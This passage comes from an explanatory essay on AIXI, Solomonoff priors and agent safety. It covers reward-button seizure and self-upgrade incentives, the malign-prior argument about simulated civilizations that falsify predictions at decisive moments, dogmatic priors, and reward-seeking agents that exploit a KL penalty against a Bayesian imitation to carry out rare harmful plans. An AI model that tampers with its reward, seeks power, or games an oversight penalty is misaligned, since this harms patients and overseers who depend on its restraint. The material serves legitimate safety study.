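to the expected number of people. These contributions add up to at most 1, and dividing by the probability of the agent's data leaves a finite number. The agent can therefore value every person equally without the infinite sums that Solomonoff's prior produces. De Blanc's 2007 theorem doesn't apply because some short programs run so long that no computable function of their length keeps their weights above a positive limit.

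But the penalty for running time cancels the effect of population size. A hypothesis with a billion people can add no more to the sum than an equally long program with one person, so the agent gives little extra weight to the possibility that its choices affect a very large population. The sum also stays finite only for some goals. A program can write a million-digit number in about a million steps, so an agent that valued the largest number stored in any computer would still have infinite expected utility.

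Preferences about opponents that can simulate the agent are the hardest to preserve. Suppose a hospital robot guards two doors, and an intruder runs a copy of the robot's predictor and always picks the door to which the copy assigns the lower probability. If the predictor is computable, the diagonal argument shows that the robot will never learn to expect the right door, even if its designer gave it a strong preference for stopping this intruder.

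Leike and colleagues' reflective class can include an intruder as powerful as the agent it opposes. But a robot that has to act can't wait for the approximation of reflective AIXI to settle. If the robot's designer stops the computation after a fixed number of steps, the resulting predictor is computable, and an intruder with a faster computer can run it.

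## Does a wider hypothesis space make the agent safer or more dangerous?

An agent that can represent damage to its own processor can also represent an upgrade. Suppose a hospital robot earns 0.6 units of reward per cycle and has 1,000 cycles left. A faster processor would let it make better decisions and earn 0.7 per cycle, but it would lose 5 units of reward during installation. A robot that models its own hardware values the upgrade at 0.1 × 1,000 − 5 = 95. A Cartesian robot assumes that it will choose the best action in every later cycle regardless of its processor, so it expects only the loss of 5 units. The calculation is the same whether the reward comes from healthy patients or from a monitor the robot has tampered with.

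Bensinger's character Rob says Cartesian agents wouldn't undergo an intelligence explosion. If he is right, widening the hypothesis space removes a limit that also protects people from an agent with the wrong goal.

*The Problem with AIXI* gives two answers to this. The first is that Cartesian agents are dangerous anyway, because an agent can learn to seize its reward button without knowing anything about its own hardware. The second is that people or the agents themselves would replace the Cartesian design. Rob argues that somebody would have to remove it before making much progress on other improvements. He adds that if an AIXI with unlimited computing power built computable AIs to work in its world, it would soon learn not to make them Cartesian.

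Rob's remark about building other AIs suggests that the protection is weak. A Cartesian robot has no reason to upgrade itself, but it can predict what a separate machine in its environment would do, so it may have a reason to build one. Its programmers can also install the faster processor themselves.

The danger from the reward button and the limit on self-improvement also matter most for different machines. An ideal AIXI has unlimited computing power and doesn't need an upgrade to overpower anyone. A physical Cartesian robot is only as capable as the hardware people gave it, so its failure to improve that hardware could matter a great deal. But Rob doubts that designers can rely on a blind spot. He says a false belief in Xia's simulated hell would lead to other delusions, and an agent with such beliefs would probably be fragile and unpredictable.

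### Hypotheses with hostile inhabitants

A large hypothesis space may also contain hypotheses that are dangerous in themselves. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior gives a lot of weight to programs in which intelligent beings deliberately steer the predictions. Researchers call such a prior malign. The argument, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* also sets out, has six steps:

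1. Some short programs, such as the Game of Life, simulate whole universes.
2. Intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes. The program needs few or no extra bits to describe them, because they develop from its laws.
3. A civilization in one of these universes realizes that somebody elsewhere may be using a universal prior to make important decisions, and that its own universe is simple enough to be one of the hypotheses.
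4. The civilization looks for places in its universe from which a short program might read its output. It writes there the data that it expects the other person's predictor to receive.
5. As long as these data are accurate, the program keeps its weight relative to the honest hypothesis, which describes where the data really come from.
6. When an important decision comes up, the civilization writes something false. If its program has more weight than the honest hypothesis, the predictor believes the false data.

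The argument depends on which description is shorter. The correct hypothesis about a hospital robot's camera has to describe the laws of physics and then pick out that camera from everything else in the universe. The hostile program has to describe a universe and a way to read data from it, but it doesn't have to specify the camera, because its inhabitants find the camera themselves. Suppose the correct hypothesis takes 500 bits, the hostile program takes 480, and both have fitted the data so far. The robot then favors the hostile program by $2^{20}$, or about a million, to 1. The robot will unlock the pharmacy for a stranger if that program predicts that doing so will be followed by all the patients recovering.

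Michael Cohen disputed this in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. In his model, each program runs on a machine that calculates on work tapes and writes its results on a separate output tape. The beings are patterns on the work tapes, and nothing they can observe depends on the output tape, so they can't find out which events in their universe produce output. In one of his examples, a machine has 80 output instructions, and each is equally likely to write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. This leaves $3^{80}$ possible output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the beings can't reduce however intelligent they are.

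Christiano replied that the honest hypothesis faces a similar difficulty. A machine that simulates physics doesn't naturally print the data from one particular camera, so it needs many extra instructions to find them. The beings can choose signals that are easier to find, such as the highest-energy events in their universe. They can also use many channels at once and ignore any output rule they can't influence. The hypothesis involving these beings doesn't have to assume that they are certain to try, since a probability of only 1% adds about 7 bits.

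Cohen then estimated how many bits each part of the story would take. For each estimate, he gave a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the figure he would reach after another hour of work.

| What has to be specified | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Beings with goals evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The beings correctly guess which output they control | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
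| They decide to imitate data that matter to decision-makers | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to falsify the data at some point | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the hostile program** | **96, later 81** | |
| **A program that finds such data directly, without any beings** | **30** | 18–100 |

The direct program in the last row also concentrates on data that matter to decision-makers, but it contains nobody who might falsify them. With Cohen's later figures, it is 51 bits shorter than the hostile program, so it has about $2 \times 10^{15}$ times the weight. But his ranges are too wide to show which program is shorter. The low ends for the hostile program add up to only 44 bits, and the direct program could take as many as 100.

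Christiano objected that a program can search more easily for a signal that a civilization designed to be found than for data that happen to be important. He also noted that Cohen's estimates of 15 and 5 bits for the two decisions imply that about one civilization in a million would make the attempt, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. His main doubt was whether any advanced civilization would be motivated to try.

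### The later debate

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why the argument now seems partly right to a former skeptic. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer. Its prior doesn't favor robots as the source of the data, as in Kosoy and Appel's example of dust in outer space, so the honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify a sensor on a machine that makes predictions. A hostile civilization cares only about influencing decision-makers, so its program needs no extra bits for most of this description.

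The hostile program's advantage would thus come partly from the Cartesian boundary that Bensinger wanted to remove. Suppose 50 of the honest hypothesis's 500 bits specify that the data go to a predicting machine. A prior that already assumed this would shorten the honest hypothesis to 450 bits. The prior odds would then change from about a million to 1 for the 480-bit hostile program to about a billion to 1 for the honest hypothesis. AIXI's hypothesis space already contains hostile programs, because they are ordinary computable worlds. Bensinger's proposal wouldn't add them, and it might reduce their influence.

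For the attack to work, according to *Changing my mind*, the hostile universe also has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late moment takes more bits. Its inhabitants need enormous computing power and a strong wish to influence other mathematical universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals who want different things. The predictor also gradually learns that nobody interferes at decisive moments, though it might still treat interference as a real possibility for many years. The post concludes that Solomonoff's prior probably isn't malign in practice.

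*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses a further condition, that the civilization must understand the predictor well enough to control it while using less computing power than the predictor needs. A critic doubted that such a gap exists. The reply was that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. Beings in a computable universe could only approximate Solomonoff's exact predictor.

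A speed prior might help, because a hostile universe that takes $2^{100}$ steps to simulate would lose 100 bits of weight. But fully simulating the real universe would also be very slow, and a reader's comment on *Changing my mind* points out that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis. The predictor would probably rely on some efficient prediction program instead, and that program could have goals of its own.

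Another reader suggests that an agent with a better decision theory could refuse to be influenced, so hostile civilizations would have no reason to simulate it. The objection is that an agent has to rely on its beliefs to make any decision, and a hostile hypothesis would seem to it like an ordinary belief about the world.

### A prior that keeps the agent in a bad policy

A universal prior can also make an agent act badly without hostile beings. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow any computable policy the designer chooses, including a very bad one. The matching-pennies players who never tried a better move had priors of this kind.

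The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and adds an environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ makes exactly the same predictions as $\xi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Evidence can't change the ratio of 1 to $\varepsilon$ between the two parts while the agent follows $\pi$, because they predict the same things. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, a departure is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The agent therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, for example, a hospital robot that earns 0.3 per cycle by cleaning corridors never tries helping patients, which would earn it 0.9.

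The mixture $\xi'$ gives every environment in AIXI's class a positive weight, as Solomonoff's does, so the true world can be in the hypothesis space the whole time. Adding hypotheses doesn't necessarily change the robot's behavior, because the problem is how the prior distributes its weight. By Leike and Hutter's measure, programs from the original universal machine need only 4 extra bits to run on the machine that produces this prior.

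The same thing can happen in a simple prediction task with a reward of 1 for each correct bit and 0 for each wrong one. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about the current cycle would avoid this, because a threat to its later rewards can't deter it.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent with two actions and a fixed lifetime. Each program starts with one extra bit for every cycle of that lifetime, and if a cycle's bit is 1, the machine swaps the two actions in that cycle. For every program that rewards one action in a given cycle, another program with the same prior weight rewards the other action. All policies then have the same expected reward, so AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

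These results also undermine some standards by which a designer might judge an agent:

- Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence averages a policy's reward over all the environments, using a universal prior. For a suitable prior, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.
- A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better in some environment without doing worse in another. AIXI meets this standard, but so does every other policy, because the class is so large that it contains environments that reward any given policy and punish its rivals.

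Defenders of AIXI can't easily dismiss the bad priors as unnatural, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural universal machine. A designer could allow only machines for which a short program translates to and from some reference machine, but the choice of reference machine would be arbitrary. The problem also doesn't depend on AIXI's particular class of environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes that don't contain their own Bayesian mixture, by giving each environment a variant with much more prior weight that punishes departures from the policy.

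A designer could use a dogmatic prior to hold an agent to a safe policy. But someone would first have to write that policy as a program, and the agent could abandon it once the policy's expected reward fell below $\varepsilon$. This could happen in an emergency, when safe behavior matters most.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

A predictor that makes only finitely many serious errors can still be unsafe. The reflective predictor in the earlier example makes at most 6,578 of them on a 1,000-bit rule. If each error reduces reward by 1 unit, the average loss over a million steps is below 0.007 units per step. But if one error leads the robot to unlock the pharmacy and a patient dies, later accuracy doesn't undo the death.

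The error bound also doesn't rule out the hostile program. When the program makes its false prediction, the predictor gives the correct data a probability of about one in a million and loses 20 bits. The bound for a 500-bit world allows a total loss of 500 bits, enough for 25 such errors. Bayes' rule removes the hostile program as soon as its prediction fails, but by then the robot has acted. In the comments on *Changing my mind*, one reader also objected to relying on a bound, because a hypothesis with its own goals can predict accurately almost all the time and save its false predictions for when they matter most.

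For AIXI, the bounds also apply only to what follows from its own actions, so it can stay wrong about the effects of actions it never takes. A robot might predict events on the ward perfectly but have a false belief about the pharmacy door, and discover the mistake only when it opens the door.

Some errors are unavoidable in a hypothesis space as large as AIXI's. Suppose the agent must first press one of two buttons. In one computable world, the left button leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right button to 0 forever. In another computable world, the rewards are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in, so no learning method can guarantee success in both. Adding more worlds to the hypothesis space doesn't change this.

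Removing worlds from the hypothesis space can allow a Bayesian agent's policy to become optimal. *Bad Universal Priors* mentions one class of environments where this happens, if the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes. In this class, the agent can see the current state of its world and can always get back to any state it has left, so it can recover from any mistake it makes while experimenting. A hospital is outside this class because no action can bring a dead patient back.

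Designers could settle for a weaker guarantee, that the agent's average shortfall tends to zero. The agent described earlier that keeps exploring meets this guarantee in every computable environment. But Leike and Hutter warn that such an agent has to take exploratory actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the guarantee by entering a trap, just as the robot that destroyed itself with an anvil still counted as playing optimally.

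### An open-minded model of a trusted person

Designers can try to prevent irreversible acts by keeping the agent close to what a trusted person would do. One method is to train a model that imitates the person and penalize the agent for departing from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

where $a$ runs over possible series of actions, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\beta$ is the imitation. If the agent is certain to follow a series of actions to which the imitation gives a probability of $2^{-30}$, the penalty is 30 bits. If the imitation gives it a probability of zero, the penalty is infinite.

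*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this restraint can fail when the imitation is Bayesian. Suppose a trusted nurse would never disconnect a ventilator, but the imitation gives that action a probability of 1% because the evidence doesn't rule it out. A robot that disconnects the ventilator 1% of the time matches the imitation exactly and receives no penalty, even though its penalty would be infinite if measured against the real nurse.

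A small probability can even permit a long plan. Suppose the imitation assigns a weight of $2^{-30}$ to the hypothesis that the nurse will follow a certain reward-maximizing plan after the first power cut. The robot waits for a power cut and then follows the plan. The imitation assigns the whole series of actions a probability of at least $2^{-30}$, so the robot's lifetime penalty is at most 30 bits, even if the plan has thousands of steps. Most of the penalty comes from the first few steps. These raise the probability the imitation assigns to the nurse following the plan, so later steps add almost nothing to the penalty.

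An imitation based on Solomonoff's prior always contains such hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues prove this in four steps:

1. Take any program $\nu$ that models the person, and any event $E$ that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that copies $\nu$ until $E$ happens and then searches for a policy that earns more than some target value $v$, which can be close to the maximum.
3. The second program is longer by at most $\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d$ bits. The terms are the complexity of the agent's utility function, the complexity of the event, the complexity of a number that the search needs as input, and a small constant for the search itself. That number is the target value multiplied by the imitation's probability for the history $h$.
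4. Because $E$ has never happened, no evidence distinguishes the two programs. Programs of the second kind therefore keep at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and the agent can earn more than $v$ for a penalty of at most about $\Delta$ bits.

More training data on the person helps little. The term $K(E)$ grows only as simple events occur, leaving more complex ones still to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as $\log\log\log t$, where $t$ is the time so far. A robot with years of training may still encounter its first power cut, just as self-driving cars keep encountering road conditions that were missing from their large datasets.

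A different measure of distance might do worse. Suppose the designer uses a perfect model of the nurse and limits the total variation distance to 1%. The robot could then disconnect the ventilator 1% of the time, whereas any finite limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence would forbid it.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They found that the model tended not to rule out simple behaviors, and that an agent trained by reward exploited this even though they penalized it for departing from the model. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports part of the argument, but they acknowledge it doesn't show that policies with nearly the maximum reward are simple in practice.

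The danger comes from combining an imitation with a reward-seeking agent. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and answer six arguments to the contrary. An imitation that gives a disastrous plan a probability of one in a billion will carry it out about once in a billion tries, but a reward-seeking agent may choose that plan every time for a penalty of only 30 bits.

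### Pessimistic agents

The agents described above average over their hypotheses. A hypothesis with little weight can have much more effect on an agent that plans for the worst case. Suppose an agent gives 1% probability to a hypothesis in which a risky act is disastrous. The act gives a reward of −50 if that hypothesis is true and 1 otherwise, while a safe act always gives 0.4.

| Agent | Value of the risky act with the 1% hypothesis | Choice | Value of the risky act without it | Choice |
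|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.49 | Risky | 1 | Risky |
| Worst-case | −50 | Safe | 1 | Risky |

The averaging agent takes the risk even if its hypothesis space includes the disaster. It would choose the safe act only if it gave the disaster a probability above about 1.2%. The worst-case agent takes the risk only if its hypothesis space lacks the 1% disaster hypothesis. A wider hypothesis space thus makes this agent safer even when its utility function stays the same.

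But a worst-case agent can't consider every hypothesis in a universal class. For each action, including the safe one, some program predicts disaster, so the agent would have no basis for choosing, like the delivery robot whose model ruled out no outcomes.

In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that considers only its most probable models of the world, adding them in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among these models. It can also defer to a mentor, such as a person, when its own prospects look too poor compared with the mentor's. With a threshold of 95%, the agent in the example above would consider only the 99% hypothesis and take the risk. With a threshold of 99.5%, it would also consider the 1% hypothesis and choose the safe act.

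Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They also proved that, with a high enough threshold and a suitable class of models, the agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a given kind that has never happened before. The designers don't have to list the events they want it to avoid.

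Extra hypotheses can provide this protection. Suppose the hypothesis space includes a twin of the agent's best model of the hospital. The twin makes the same predictions until somebody disconnects a ventilator, and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. If nobody has ever disconnected one, no evidence can rule out the twin. If the twin is 10 bits longer, it has 1/1,025 of the pair's combined weight, or just under 0.1%. With a threshold of 99.95%, the agent has to take the twin into account, so it won't disconnect a ventilator if it has a better option. Without the twin in the hypothesis space, this protection would disappear.

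Similar twins made the dogmatic prior and the open-minded imitation dangerous. In all three cases, a program agrees with the evidence so far and departs from it only after something new happens. A heavily weighted twin that predicts punishment for new actions can trap an averaging agent in a bad policy, and a twin that predicts new behavior from a trusted person can allow a reward-seeking agent to behave that way. But a twin that predicts disaster gives the pessimistic agent a reason to leave things as they are or ask the mentor.

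This caution may lead the agent to avoid both harmful new events and medical breakthroughs, because it can't tell them apart from the twin alone. It needs a higher threshold to avoid more complicated events, because their twins take more bits and have less weight. A higher threshold also lowers its worst-case estimates, which can make it defer to the mentor more often. The agent is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the mentor, and it may repeat harmful things the mentor has already done. Computers could also only approximate the exact agent.

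Pessimism could also make hostile hypotheses more dangerous. Suppose the agent assigns 1% probability to a program whose inhabitants threaten it with a reward of 0 forever unless it unlocks the pharmacy. If it complies, its expected reward is 0.5 under every hypothesis, and if it refuses, its expected reward is 0.6 under all the others. An agent that averages over hypotheses would lose 0.099 by giving in and gain only 0.005, so it ignores the threat. A worst-case agent that considers this program compares 0 with 0.5 and unlocks the pharmacy. A mentor can prevent this only if the agent defers, and the inhabitants might threaten to punish deferring too.

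Cohen and colleagues apply similar caution to imitating a trusted person. They replace the Bayesian imitation with one that asks for help when uncertain, and change the rule from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". One way to build such an imitation is to give each action the lowest probability that any leading model of the person assigns it. The imitation asks for help with the remaining probability.

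| Action | First model of the nurse | Second model | Cautious imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Recharge | 35% | 50% | 35% |
| Disconnect the ventilator | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 15% |

If one of the leading models is accurate, the cautious imitation never gives an action a higher probability than the nurse would. A robot's divergence from the nurse is then no larger than its divergence from the imitation, so limiting its divergence from the imitation also limits its divergence from the nurse. With any finite penalty, the robot in the table can't disconnect the ventilator. This works only if the accurate model is in the hypothesis space and has enough weight to be among the leading ones. Like full Bayesian imitation, the method is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues write that they lack the tools to test it in practice.
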